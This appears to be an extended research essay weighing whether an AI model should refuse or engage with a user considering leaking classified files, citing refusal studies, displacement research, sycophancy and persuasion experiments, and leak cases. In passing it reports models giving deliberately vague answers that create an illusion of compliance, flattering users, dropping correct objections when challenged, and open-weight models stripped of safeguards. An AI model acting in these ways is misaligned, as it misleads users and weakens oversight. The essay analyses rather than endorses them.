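Researchers have begun to measure how users react when chatbots refuse requests. None of their studies involves people known to be planning a leak, and most record only what users felt or typed next. Research on crime, banned online communities and interrupted suicide attempts follows people for longer. But in those studies a lock, a ban or another person stopped people, and each is a firmer obstacle than a chatbot's refusal.

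### How refused users feel

*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed experiment, in which 480 people in the United States each put eight questions to simulated chatbots, producing 3,840 rated replies. Every question looked innocent, and the researchers gave each participant a harmless or a harmful reason for asking it. For example, someone asking how companies protect their innovations played either a consultant to a start-up or a person trying to get a competitor's secrets.

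The chatbots gave five types of reply. One was a full answer, and the other four held something back. The table gives the average change in two ratings compared with a full answer, on scales from 1 to 7:

| Reply | What it does | Willingness to use the chatbot again | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | Declines and adds nothing | −2.98 | +2.85 |
| Explained refusal | Declines and gives a reason | −2.19 | +2.31 |
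| Redirection | Declines and offers related information | −2.25 | +2.27 |
| Partial compliance | Gives general information and does not mention that it is holding anything back | −1.21 | +1.11 |

Partial compliance cut the bad impression by more than half compared with a direct refusal, on every rating the researchers collected. Participants' assigned motives made almost no difference to the ratings overall, but they did affect how well partial compliance worked. Partial compliance restored about three quarters of the lost willingness to return among people with a harmless motive, and slightly under half among people with a harmful one.

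These ratings measure people's feelings and their willingness to return to a chatbot, which are poor guides to what someone does with a secret file. An official might still call a lawyer after an annoying refusal, or post everything after a reply they liked. The participants were also role-playing in single exchanges, with nothing at stake.

The winning reply also has an honesty problem. Zheng and colleagues define partial compliance as "deliberately vague" and write that it creates an "illusion of compliance". If the official asks what she can do about an illegal programme and gets a pleasant paragraph about oversight bodies in general, she may think she has heard everything useful and not look for the inspector general's procedure or a lawyer who knows it. After a plain refusal, she would at least know to ask somebody else.

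In the engaged reply described earlier, the AI says openly what it will not do, so the closest match in the experiment is redirection. Redirection recovered only about a quarter of the lost willingness to return, so the study's main result only weakly supports harm-reduction guidance. However, the engaged reply contains much more than the experiment's redirections, which mostly pointed to general resources on a safer topic.

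*LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed almost 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena), a website where people send a prompt to two models and pick the better reply. Refusals on ethical grounds won 8 percent of their match-ups, compared with 16 percent for refusals on technical grounds, such as having no access to current data, and 36 percent for normal replies. Voters were less harsh on refusals when the prompt was highly sensitive, such as one involving something illegal, and when the refusal was detailed and addressed what they had asked. An official who asks about breaking secrecy law may therefore resent a refusal less than someone who makes a less sensitive request.

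Dislike of refusals can lead people to accept bad answers. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 participants a mixture of true answers, false answers and refusals. The refusals were for lack of knowledge, not safety. Participants were more satisfied with the false answers than with the refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. Explaining a refusal raised satisfaction only when refusals were rare. If the official reacts the same way, she may settle for any source that answers confidently, including one that wrongly tells her the law protects whistleblowers who go to the press.

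### What refused users type next

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, comes closer to measuring behaviour. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same model sometimes answers a question and sometimes refuses it. Kireyev used this as a natural experiment, comparing how often people in public logs from 15 models sent another message after a slightly risky prompt was refused with how often others did after a nearly identical prompt was answered.

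Thirteen combinations of model and dataset had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven, a refusal lowered the chance that the user would send another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. In the other six, it had no clear effect.

Without matching similar prompts, Kireyev would have greatly overestimated the effect of refusals. For one model, refused users were 21 percentage points less likely to continue, but the gap shrank to about 3 points after matching. People who send risky prompts tend to leave early whatever the reply is. The same problem affects any attempt to blame a refusal for what a leaker did afterwards, because the people a chatbot refuses differ from the people it answers.

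Most users who stayed after a refusal kept pressing. Of the follow-up messages with any text, 58 percent repeated or rephrased the refused request, and another 20 percent escalated with threats or attempts to manipulate the model. When the model had answered, only 6.5 percent of follow-ups used such tactics. The users who persisted after a refusal resemble determined would-be leakers.

The logs end with the conversation, so they don't show what people who left did next. Some may have lost interest, as an impulsive leaker might, while others may have opened a different chatbot within a minute. The newest logs also date from July 2025, and Kireyev warns that both datasets over-represent enthusiasts and testers.

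These results mean that the conversation often continues after a first refusal. If the official asks again, the assistant has a second chance to mention the inspector general, which it wastes if it only repeats the refusal. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of emotionally and ethically sensitive conversations, found that refusals repeated word for word led to a dead end, where the user escalated or stopped. It recommends following a safety warning with some recognition of the user's point of view and a constructive next step.

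### Where else a refused user can ask

A refused user can also take the question to another model. In *User preferences for large language model refusals*, Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) used votes from LMArena to estimate how much this matters. They used a discrete choice model, a method for inferring what people value from their choices, assuming they pick the option they value most. They applied it to users' decisions about whether to send a risky prompt and which language model gives the best reply, given the chance of a refusal.

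One paper found that proprietary models give better answers and hold larger market shares, but also refuse more. Their refusals let weaker open-source models compete for risky prompts. If every model had to follow the same moderation policy, the proprietary ones could gain share, which implies that lenient rules help attract users to the open-source models.

That is a kind of displacement, from one model to another, and it fits a user who already wants a risky answer. But it is weak evidence of how many people would switch, because a voter on LMArena only has to click on one of two replies shown side by side, while an official who has been refused has to find a different model. The market shares are also calculated from votes rather than from observations of users switching models.

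In late 2026, a would-be leaker whom one AI refuses can try many others. Commercial assistants differ widely in what they refuse. She can also use open-weight models, whose developers publish the files needed to run and alter them. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), people have modified thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and nobody can centrally monitor their use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards themselves, and that the concern is highly motivated malicious actors.

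A model without safeguards could be worse than no adviser, because it might help the official plan the leak without mentioning the informants in the files. Switching to such a model is less drastic than visiting an embassy, but it takes much less effort and is probably more common.

This evidence supports engagement only for some users. An AI that engages still withholds operational help, so an official who wants help getting files out of the building has the same reason to leave as after a refusal. Guidance might keep only those users who wanted to know about the law, the risks and their options, and who would have looked elsewhere for that information after a refusal.

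### When crime prevention blocks an opportunity

Critics of locks, cameras and street lighting have argued that offenders just go elsewhere, and criminologists have tested for this displacement for decades. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that made particular crimes harder or riskier to commit. They looked for displacement and for its opposite, diffusion of benefit, in which crime also falls outside the project's target.

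More than 570 checks showed signs of displacement in 26 percent of cases and of diffusion of benefits in 27 percent. In 13 studies that allowed a fuller calculation, less crime moved to nearby areas, on average, than was prevented. In *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives*, Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011) similarly found that when policing was aimed at particular places, displacement was far from inevitable and diffusion was more likely.

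The even split hides a difference that matters for leaks. The breakdown below comes from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*:

| What offenders might change | Checks | Signs of displacement | Signs of diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of crime | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |

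Diffusion was more common than displacement only in the checks on place. A burglar who hears about new patrols may also avoid the neighbouring streets, but leaking has no equivalent of those streets. An official who switches from a newspaper to an anonymous dump is changing her method or her target. In the checks on anything other than place, displacement appeared in 28 percent and diffusion in 17 percent. These figures are less reassuring for defenders of refusal than the headline figures, though displacement was still absent from most checks.

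The percentages are shares of checks, so the 22 percent figure is not the share of thieves who found a new method. The Center's *Appendix A* explains that two reviewers recorded whether each evaluation contained evidence "consistent with" displacement, and describes the results as a general guide. Some displacement also goes unnoticed because offenders move to another jurisdiction or to crimes that victims seldom report. A leaker who secretly approaches a foreign government would be equally hard to count.

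Whether people look for another way seems to depend largely on their motivation. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing concludes that opportunistic offenders usually give up when a crime becomes harder, while career criminals and people with addictions are more likely to find another way. When Sweden tightened identity checks on cheques, cheque fraud fell sharply and researchers found no sign that offenders had switched to other crimes. On this evidence, refusal should deter an employee who is angry after a bad week. The claim that refusal pushes people toward riskier disclosure is most plausible for someone who has spent a year deciding to act.

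Offenders who do switch when one route is closed also tend to choose places, targets and methods they already know. A refused official would therefore be more likely to post in a chat group she already belongs to than to contact an embassy, which would be frightening and require her to learn something new. Posting in the chat group is still careless, and it takes no skill.

Two differences limit how far these findings apply to chatbots. A lock stops a burglar from using that door, but a refusal leaves every route to disclosure open, so it should lead fewer people to give up or switch to another route than a lock does. The studies also compare blocked opportunities with open ones, whereas the argument about leaks compares refusal with guidance. None of the studies tested talking to would-be burglars about safer alternatives instead of installing a lock.

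### When a website bans a community

Online bans offer a closer comparison, because a new website can be as easy to reach as the old one. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) examines two communities on the discussion site Reddit. Reddit banned Incels, a community for men who describe themselves as involuntarily celibate, in November 2017. In February 2020, it stopped most members of The_Donald, a community that supported Donald Trump, from posting there. Leaders of both communities had a standalone website ready or built one quickly, and urged members to move there.

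The researchers used more than six million posts to compare the 120 days before each measure with the 120 days after it. Daily posts fell by 55 percent of their earlier average in the Trump community and by 73 percent in the Incel one. Both also had fewer active users and fewer newcomers.

The people who moved had been unusually active on Reddit. Members of the Trump community whose usernames appeared on both sites had averaged 127 posts there during those 120 days, compared with 37 for all the community's users. Most of them posted less on the new site. The most active 25% posted about a quarter as much as before, while the least active 25% posted roughly twice as much. Chance would produce some of that increase, since people who post very little in one period often post more in the next.

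Among the Trump community's posts that mentioned its favourite enemies, such as Democrats, the share that software rated as severely toxic rose 42 percent from its earlier level right after the move, then slowly declined. The Incel community showed no significant change in toxicity.

A ban therefore seems to make casual members stop or drift away, while committed ones carry on somewhere with fewer rules. For a leaker, that move would be roughly like choosing a site that posts whatever it receives over a careful newspaper. The fall in numbers supports refusal, but the rise in hostility supports the claim that refusal pushes people toward riskier routes.

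If the Trump community's posts fell to 45 percent of their former number and the share that were toxic rose to 1.42 times its former level, the community posted roughly 64 percent as many toxic posts on the new site as it had before the ban (0.45 × 1.42). The ban reduced the total number of toxic posts even though the remaining members were more hostile.

The balance of harm and benefit could be different for leaks. One toxic post does a little harm, so losing half the posters is a large gain. But a single official who carries on can expose every informant named in an unredacted file, even if most others stop. Displacement is less likely than it was for these communities, however, because she would be moving alone, without organisers to build a new site and tell her where it is.

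### When someone interrupts an impulsive act

The strongest evidence that people may never carry out an act after being blocked comes from suicide prevention. Seiden's *Where are They now?* tested the claim, made by opponents of physical barriers at one well-known site, that people would just go elsewhere. It traced 515 people who were stopped while attempting suicide there between 1937 and 1971. About 90 percent had not gone on to die by suicide or other violence, although the group's suicide rate remained well above that of the general population.

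Stopping someone during a suicidal crisis can save their life for good, but the danger sometimes remains after the crisis passes. *Completed Suicide After a Suicide Attempt* followed patients for 37 years after an attempt and found that suicides continued throughout that period, with the highest risk in the first months and years.

These studies apply to the impulsive would-be leaker, such as someone who has just lost an argument with a manager and has the files at hand. They support adding delay in such cases, and a refusal may add some. They are much less relevant to an official who believes a programme is illegal, because her reason for acting will last as long as the programme does.

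Seiden's study is only loosely comparable to a chatbot's refusal, even for impulsive leakers. In his study, someone physically intervened, but a chatbot that ends the conversation leaves the user alone with the files. An engaged reply also asks the user to wait and keeps her talking in the meantime. No study has tested whether refusing or engaging makes more people wait.

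## Whether guidance encourages people who would have stopped

An engaged reply asks the official to wait, but if she is hesitant, the conversation could also lead her to leak. Calm discussion of a leak might make leaking seem acceptable. Information about penalties and routes might make it less frightening. An agreeable chatbot might confirm her belief that she is right and her agency is wrong. In the earlier formula, each of these effects would raise *D*, the number of extra people who stop under refusal, and so weaken the case for engagement.

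Nobody appears to have measured any of this in would-be leakers. The best evidence on acceptability and fear comes from services for people who use drugs, and the evidence on agreeable chatbots comes from experiments on personal advice.

### Whether harm reduction increased drug use

Critics of needle exchanges had a similar worry. According to *Assessing the Efficacy of Needle Exchange Programs*, an exchange might promote drug use by "condoning" it, by making injection easier or by drawing in new users. But it might also reduce drug use by bringing people into treatment.

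In *Needle exchange and injection drug use frequency* (2003), Fisher, Fenaughty and colleagues tested whether a needle exchange increases drug use. Between 1997 and 2000, they randomly assigned about 650 people who injected drugs in Anchorage, Alaska, either to an exchange or to a group that bought needles from pharmacies. The exchange did not increase drug use (Relias Media, *Needle exchanges do not boost drug use, study says*). Random assignment makes this the strongest study of the question, but both groups could get clean needles, so the equivalent trial for leaks would compare two kinds of guidance rather than guidance and refusal.

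A doubtful official has never leaked before, so she has more in common with people who have never injected drugs than with people who already do. *Syringe and needle exchange as HIV/AIDS prevention for injection drug users* (1994) has some evidence on newcomers, from 5,644 interviews in San Francisco over five and a half years. Injecting fell from 1.9 times a day to 0.7, and the share of drug users who had recently started injecting fell from 3 percent to 1 percent. The study had no comparison city, so both figures might have fallen without the needle exchange.

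In Seattle, former users of a needle exchange were more likely to report a substantial drop in injecting than people who had never used one, according to *Reduced injection frequency and increased entry and retention in drug treatment* (2000). However, some former users may have left the exchange because they had already cut down and needed fewer needles.

The evidence on supervised consumption sites is weaker. Kinnard, Howe and colleagues (2014), in *Self-reported changes in drug use behaviors and syringe disposal methods*, asked 41 users of a site in Copenhagen whether their injecting had changed since the site opened. Twenty-seven reported no change, five injected less and two injected more. A review of earlier reviews, *The effectiveness of substance use interventions for homeless and vulnerably housed persons*, rated the certainty of the evidence on these sites as low or very low.

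Naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses, allows a more direct test of whether people take more risks when an activity becomes safer. *Injection Drug Use Frequency Before and After Take-Home Naloxone Training* (Colledge-Frisby, Rathnayake and colleagues, 2023) followed 1,328 people who injected drugs and found no change in how often they injected after they learned to use naloxone. Another programme gave out pipes so that people could smoke heroin instead of injecting it, which is a little like steering a leaker to a less dangerous route. Of 250 users in *Heroin pipe distribution to reduce high-risk drug consumption behaviors*, 24 percent said the pipes had reduced their injecting, and none said the pipes had increased it.

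### How far this applies to a leak

Given these results, harm reduction is unlikely to cause a large rise in drug use among people who already inject. This is fairly reassuring about officials who have already decided to leak, but much less informative about undecided officials, because nearly everyone in these studies had started using drugs years before.

A small effect would also matter more for leaks. If a needle exchange led someone to inject slightly more often, the clean needles could still leave that person safer overall, but an official who leaks because of one conversation cannot undo the leak. In the earlier invented example with 900 casual users, leading less than 1.5 percent of them to make a careless disclosure was enough to cancel the whole advantage of engagement. Even the heroin pipe result, which found no increases among 250 people, is statistically compatible with a true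 rate of about 1.2 percent. A study of 41 people could easily miss an effect of that size.

Guidance is less likely than naloxone to encourage risk-taking. Naloxone makes an overdose less likely to kill, so people would have some reason to take more risks. A reply that engages with an official who is considering a leak does not make leaking any safer for them, and its warnings should leave most people more frightened.

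Guidance could still reassure some people. An official who thinks that giving files to a newspaper is treason, and that she could be executed for it, would learn that the death penalty applies only to some disclosures to foreign governments. That might remove the fear that was holding her back. An assistant cannot honestly leave her mistake uncorrected, but it can tell her in the same sentence what she would still lose. Her new estimate of the risk would be more accurate than her old one, so this is not the false confidence that defenders of refusal worry about.

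### When a chatbot agrees too readily

Sycophancy is the tendency of AI models to agree with or flatter their users too much. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026, first released in 2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues compared 11 models with people who had answered similar requests for advice. On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than the people did. In a test using 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto new work, the models approved in 47 percent of the replies that took a clear position.

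The researchers also ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. People whose chatbot endorsed their actions rated themselves about 25 percent more in the right and were about 10 percent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more likely to want to use it again.

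The flattering replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often. In the official's case, the informant named in her files is the person most likely to be left out.

A less warm tone would probably not solve the problem. Flattering replies made participants feel equally in the right whether the tone was warm or machine-like. Cheng and colleagues also found that people often took replies meant to be neutral as approval. An assistant that explains the law and the possible ways to disclose without comment may therefore seem to accept the plan. These findings are the best available evidence that guidance could make a leak seem acceptable, and they count against a reply that only gives information.

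Every chatbot in the experiments either approved or disapproved, so the results cannot show how flattery compares with refusal. The experiments also concerned fairly minor conflicts, and measured what people intended to do rather than what they did. An official who faces prison may be more sceptical of a chatbot's approval than someone who has quarrelled with a friend.

The models in that study, such as GPT-4o, are old by now. Research from later in 2026 gives some idea of when flattery is most likely:

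- *Social Priors* (2026) cites evidence that models give more validating answers when they treat the user as someone seeking emotional support. A distressed official may therefore get more agreement than a calm one.
- *Sweet Talkers* (2026) cites research in which simple challenges such as "Are you sure?" made models change their answers 46 percent of the time. If the official insists that she has checked everything, the assistant may drop a question it was right to ask.
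- *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) found that flattery differs between consumer apps and the access that developers use. A developer who tests only one of these may misjudge what the official will see.

A chatbot's flattery could also undermine a referral. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports the effect named in its title. An official may find a lawyer's questions harder to tolerate after talking to an agreeable chatbot.

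### When a conversation changes someone's mind

Undecided people are easy to persuade in either direction. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked nearly 4,000 Americans to talk with a chatbot about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers had told the chatbot to argue for or against the theory. In the first experiment, belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against. Participants rated the chatbot that argued for the theory as more collaborative and its arguments as stronger.

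When the researchers told the chatbot to use only accurate arguments, the rise shrank to 4.6 points, while the fall stayed at about 11. Nearly all the theories were false, so requiring accuracy favoured true conclusions. The same requirement would not always discourage a leak, because the official may be right about the programme.

Firm beliefs can also change. In *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), people's belief in a conspiracy theory they already held fell by 14.6 points, compared with 1.4 points among people who discussed an unrelated topic. A single tailored message had about 79 percent of the effect of a full conversation, which matters because the official may send one question and leave.

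Most of the effect came from evidence. In another experiment in *Just the Facts*, the usual conversation reduced belief by 10.9 points, but a chatbot that had to persuade without facts or reasoning reduced it by only 3.8. Telling people beforehand that the chatbot would try to change their minds made no detectable difference, so an assistant may be able to argue openly against a leak without losing much influence.

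The assistant can correct the official's beliefs only where it has evidence. It can show her she is wrong if she thinks a jury would have to acquit her or that no lawful channel exists. It has no evidence about the programme itself, so it can only ask what she has seen. Nobody has tested whether a question alone would change her mind as much as counterevidence does. The experiments also measured beliefs, and someone can become less sure about a programme and still post the files.

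### What happens after people get advice

Records from human advice services should show whether advice leads people to drop a plan, but most services lose touch with the people they help. The Dutch Whistleblowers Authority is a partial exception. Huis voor Klokkenluiders' *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026), its annual report, gives the reasons for closing 41 whistleblower cases:

| Why the case closed | Approximate number |
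|---|---|
| The problem was wholly or partly resolved | 15 |
| The advisers could offer no further advice | 15 |
| The person gave up because of the psychological and social strain | 2 |
| The person ended contact without giving a reason | 9 |

Only two people are known to have given up, and they did so because of strain, not because an adviser persuaded them they were wrong. The nine who ended contact might have changed their minds, gone to a journalist or grown tired of the process. The agency also lost contact with 18 percent of the people behind the 686 advice requests it closed that year. The agency suggests that some had solved their problem or reconsidered, but it does not know.

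British advisers mostly point people towards lawful channels. Protect's *NHSScotland whistleblowing helpline evaluation* lists the options its advisers gave to health workers between February and October 2019. They suggested the employer's designated whistleblowing contact 12 times, an outside regulator five times, a manager five times and a trade union three times. The list includes no journalists. When an investigation was under way, the advisers recommended waiting for its outcome before taking the concern further.

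This shows that an adviser can take a concern seriously without encouraging the caller to go public. But Protect notes that 22 of the 26 callers with public-interest concerns had already raised them, so this isn't evidence that the advice changed how anyone did so. These callers were also asking how to report a problem, whereas the official is asking about a crime.

### How to engage without encouraging

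Because people can mistake neutrality for approval, an engaged reply needs to state the case against disclosure, even if the official did not ask for it. She may have misunderstood the programme, the people who oversee it may already know, and someone named in the files could die. The assistant should also avoid flattering her. A test called ELEPHANT, which *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* uses, divides social flattery into four forms. Applied to the official, they might look like this:

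| Form of flattery | Wording that could encourage her | Better wording |
|---|---|---|
| Affirming her feelings or actions | "What you're doing takes real courage." | "I understand why this troubles you, but I don't think you should post the files." |
| Softening criticism | "There may be some legal issues to consider." | "This would be a crime, and you couldn't take it back." |
| Accepting her description of events | "Since the programme is illegal, the public should know." | "Which parts have you seen yourself, and which are you inferring?" |
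| Taking her side in a moral conflict, whichever side she is on | "You're right and your agency is wrong." | "How would someone who runs the programme defend it?" |

Asking the official what she has not verified is especially useful when the assistant has no evidence of its own. She might have read a draft that nobody approved, or an old memo about a practice that has since ended. Public Concern at Work and the University of Greenwich report that advisers ask callers whether the wrongdoing is continuing and why they want to raise it. The assistant could usefully ask her both questions. If she replies only that she is certain, the assistant should not start agreeing with her, because she has given it no new evidence.

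When the assistant argues against leaking, it should not discourage her from reporting. If it stresses her doubts and the danger to her career without saying whether it means leaking or reporting, it may talk her out of going to the inspector general as well. She does not need proof to use that channel, because it is the inspector general's job to check whether the complaint is credible.

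## How much riskier the careless routes are

An official who has heard the case against leaking may still go ahead. How much guidance can achieve then depends on how much worse a careless disclosure is than a careful one. The invented example of 100 users assumed it was five times as bad. Past leaks are too few and too different from one another to show how much worse it really is, but they give some idea of which harms an editor can prevent.

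### What a careful newsroom does

A reporter who receives a secret document first has to find out whether it is genuine and what it means. It may be a forgery, or a real draft of a plan that nobody carried out. The reporter then usually asks the agency for comment, which gives officials a chance to correct mistakes and explain why a detail is dangerous. This partly answers the Supreme Court's worry in *Snepp* that one person rarely knows enough to judge what is harmless.

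Editors decide what to leave out. When the *Washington Post* revealed the CIA's secret prisons in 2005, it agreed to American officials' request not to name the Eastern European countries involved. In 2013, the paper initially published only four of the 41 NSA slides that Snowden wanted printed in full.

A careful newsroom also tries not to expose its source. It limits how many people know who she is, leaves identifying details out of the article, and fights legal demands for its reporters' records. Protecting her can conflict with checking the material, because the person best able to confirm that a document is real often works for the government and may learn something about where it came from.

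Caution can keep important information from the public for a long time. The *New York Times* held its story on the NSA's warrantless wiretapping for more than a year after the White House objected, and published it in December 2005, after the 2004 presidential election. Careful newsrooms also make mistakes. In 2014 the *Times* posted an NSA document with such poor redactions that readers could recover an employee's name.

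### People named in the files

The diplomatic cables that Manning gave WikiLeaks after her approaches to newspapers failed come closest to a controlled comparison, because the same documents reached the public by two routes. In November 2010 the *New York Times*, the *Guardian* and three other European newspapers began publishing stories based on about 250,000 cables. They removed the names of people who might be in danger. The *Times* also told the US government which cables it planned to print and accepted some of the cuts officials asked for. WikiLeaks at first released only the cables the newspapers had chosen, with their redactions.

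The second release came in September 2011, when WikiLeaks posted the whole set of cables unredacted. An encrypted copy had been circulating online, and a book by two *Guardian* journalists had printed the password. Another website had posted the cables first. The five newspapers condemned WikiLeaks, which blamed the *Guardian*, and the *Guardian* replied that it had understood the password to be temporary. So a careful outlet protected the people in the cables for nine months, then helped to expose them by mistake.

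At least one of them, the Ethiopian journalist Argaw Ashine, fled his country that September after officials questioned him about a cable that named him, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists. But a redacted release could cause trouble too. In December 2010 the *Guardian* published a cable in which Morgan Tsvangirai, Zimbabwe's prime minister, privately supported sanctions that he opposed in public. The country's attorney general then said he would have lawyers consider whether this was treason. Redaction could not have helped Tsvangirai, because the story was about him.

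American officials disagreed about how much harm the WikiLeaks releases did:

- Robert Gates, then defence secretary, told a senator in August 2010 that the Afghan war reports had not exposed any sensitive intelligence sources or methods, although they put Afghans who had helped the United States in danger. That November he called the cables embarrassing but thought their consequences for foreign policy "fairly modest".
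- Robert Carr, the general who led the Pentagon's review, testified in 2013 that he knew of nobody named in the files who had been killed as a result. The Taliban had claimed one such killing, but the man's name was not in the files.
- The review's 2011 report, which BuzzFeed News later obtained in redacted form, expected little strategic damage from the Iraq files but potentially serious damage to informants from the Afghan ones.
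- A lawyer for the US government told a London court in 2020 that some people named in the files had since disappeared, but that the government could not prove WikiLeaks was the cause.

Julian Assange, WikiLeaks' founder, pleaded guilty in June 2024 to conspiring to obtain and disclose defence information. The judge noted that the government had identified no personal victim and sentenced him to the time he had already served in a British prison. Manning had received 35 years in 2013, but President Obama commuted the sentence and she left prison in 2017.

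The lack of known deaths is only weak evidence that releasing unredacted files is safe. Investigators would struggle to connect a killing in rural Afghanistan to one line in a file. Before the unredacted cables came out, the State Department had also spent months warning hundreds of people named in them, and had moved a few to safer places. If an official posted her files this weekend, the people named in them would get no such warning.

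Even so, the cables suggest that the 50 percent chance of harm assumed earlier for an informant in a careless disclosure was too high. Far fewer than half of the people named in the WikiLeaks files appear to have been killed or injured. The rate would be higher if harm included exile, lost work or months of fear, but nobody seems to have counted those cases.

### Secrets in a chat group

Jack Teixeira's disclosures had none of a newsroom's safeguards. He was a 21-year-old airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard who looked after military computer systems. Starting in 2022, he shared secret material, much of it about the war in Ukraine, with friends in small groups on Discord, a chat service popular with gamers. A member of one group reposted some documents elsewhere early in 2023, and by April they had reached Twitter and Telegram, where Russian users could read them.

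Nobody had checked the documents, and somebody altered one to lower the American estimate of Russian deaths and raise the estimate for Ukraine. The altered version circulated on Telegram, and many people saw it before reporters noticed the change. An official who wants to prove that a programme is illegal has a selfish reason not to release documents unchecked, because her agency could use one doctored page to discredit the rest.

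Prosecutors called the leak one of the most consequential violations of the Espionage Act in American history. In the week of Teixeira's arrest, President Biden said he knew of nothing current in the documents that was "of great consequence". CNN reported that Ukraine had changed some of its military plans because of the leak, while Ukrainian officials publicly played it down. These accounts may be compatible, since Biden spoke before anyone had finished assessing the damage and Ukraine had good reason not to tell Russia what had hurt it.

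Teixeira pleaded guilty to six counts and received 15 years in prison in November 2024. A court-martial added a dishonourable discharge in 2025. He is a poor guide to what the official would do, because he mostly seems to have wanted to inform and impress his friends, which he could not have done through a newspaper.

A foreign state that receives secrets may use them to kill people. Abraham Lemma, a former contractor who pleaded guilty in November, sent Ethiopian officials intelligence that they reportedly used in military operations, according to Mereja Media's *Former US contractor admits passing secrets to Ethiopian officials during Ethiopia’s war*.

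### The source

Reality Winner went to an outlet with a good reputation for handling secrets, but the way it handled her document helped to expose her. In May 2017 Winner, a 25-year-old NSA contractor, mailed a secret report to *The Intercept*, a news site founded to report on Snowden's files. The report described Russian attempts to hack an American voting-software supplier and local election officials. *The Intercept* did not know who had sent it. To check that it was genuine, a reporter shared a copy with people connected to the government, and the copy helped investigators narrow their search to six people. The FBI arrested Winner two days before the story appeared.

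*The Intercept* protected other people better than it protected Winner, asking the intelligence agencies for comment and agreeing to some of the cuts they wanted. Prosecutors still claimed that the disclosure had done exceptionally grave damage to national security, while Winner's supporters argued that it had warned election officials of a real threat. The site's editor later acknowledged that it had not met its own standards for protecting a source. Winner pleaded guilty and received 63 months, then the longest federal sentence for a leak to the press, and left prison in 2021.

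The investigators might have found her anyway, because her employer's records showed who had printed the report. Two current cases also suggest that much of what exposes a source is beyond a newsroom's control.

Aurelio Perez-Lugones, a systems administrator for a government contractor, is accused of leaking to Hannah Natanson, a *Washington Post* reporter. The indictment lists five articles to which she contributed (Cole, Polantz and Voytek, *Justice Department charges ex-government contractor with leaking to Washington Post reporter*). Some of her reporting in this period covered American operations against Venezuela. The government says the FBI began investigating after the first of the five articles, on 31 October 2025 (Free Speech Center, *Judge bars government from wholesale search of Washington Post reporter’s seized devices*). Agents arrested him on 8 January 2026, six days before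 they searched Natanson's home, so they did not need her devices to find him.

He has pleaded not guilty to five counts of transmitting defence information and one of keeping it. Prosecutors say he admitted mishandling classified information and told investigators he was angry about "recent government activity" (Polantz and Cole, 2026, *Possible leaker to Washington Post told officers he ‘mishandled classified information’*). In May a judge released him to home confinement with electronic monitoring and no internet. His trial is due to begin on 22 February 2027, according to Newsmax's *Judge Orders Release in Leak Case Involving WashPost Reporter* (2026).

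The damage in his case is also in dispute. In a statement reprinted in Southern Maryland News Net's *PG County Man Charged for Unlawful Transmission* (2026), an FBI official said the alleged leak threatened "exceptionally grave damage" and endangered troops. At the May hearing, a prosecutor stressed that the information was current and concerned military movements in the Caribbean. The judge called the allegations "extremely grave" but considered the risk that Perez-Lugones would leak more from memory too speculative. Officials have not publicly identified anyone the articles hurt.

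Prosecutors allege that Ian Brinksman, the CIA contractor arrested in October, took a less conventional route by passing secrets to his girlfriend, Aída Chávez, who publishes the Substack newsletter *Capital & Empire*. *DOJ Accuses CIA Contractor Of Leaking To Anti-Imperialist Substack* (Gosztola, 2026) describes articles on a risk of civil war in Israel and on Israeli pressure to assassinate Iran's lead negotiator. The Straits Times listed phone and database records among the FBI's evidence, and editing could not have changed those records.

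Most people who leak to the press are probably never caught. Between 2005 and 2009, intelligence agencies reported 183 leaks to the Justice Department, and investigators identified 14 suspects, about one for every 13 reports, according to figures the department gave Congress in 2010. Agencies now keep much more detailed records of who opens a file, so the official should not assume that her own odds are as good. A list of prosecuted sources leaves out people who were never caught, so it makes both careful outlets and dumps look riskier for sources than they are.

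### Is a newsletter a careless route?

A newsletter run by one person could be careful or careless. Chávez had reported for *The Nation* and *The Intercept*, and Drop Site News co-published one of the five articles, but the public accounts don't include what she checked or left out. Prosecutors claim that Brinksman helped edit her work, and U.S. Press Freedom Tracker describes the two exchanging edits on an article in which investigators found no classified information. Having someone independent of the source decide what is safe to print matters more than whether the outlet is a newspaper or a newsletter, and that check may be missing if the source also edits the articles.

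Officials and Chávez's defenders disagree about the harm. John Ratcliffe, the CIA's director, said in the U.S. Department of Justice announcement that such leaks gravely endanger intelligence sources, operations and officers. A classification official confirmed to investigators that the five articles contained classified information, according to Fakti.bg's *FBI Arrests CIA Contractor for Leaking Secrets on Substack* (2026). But classified information can be released without hurting anyone. Defending Rights and Dissent, a civil liberties group, considers the information of great public interest and the charge an abuse of the Espionage Act.

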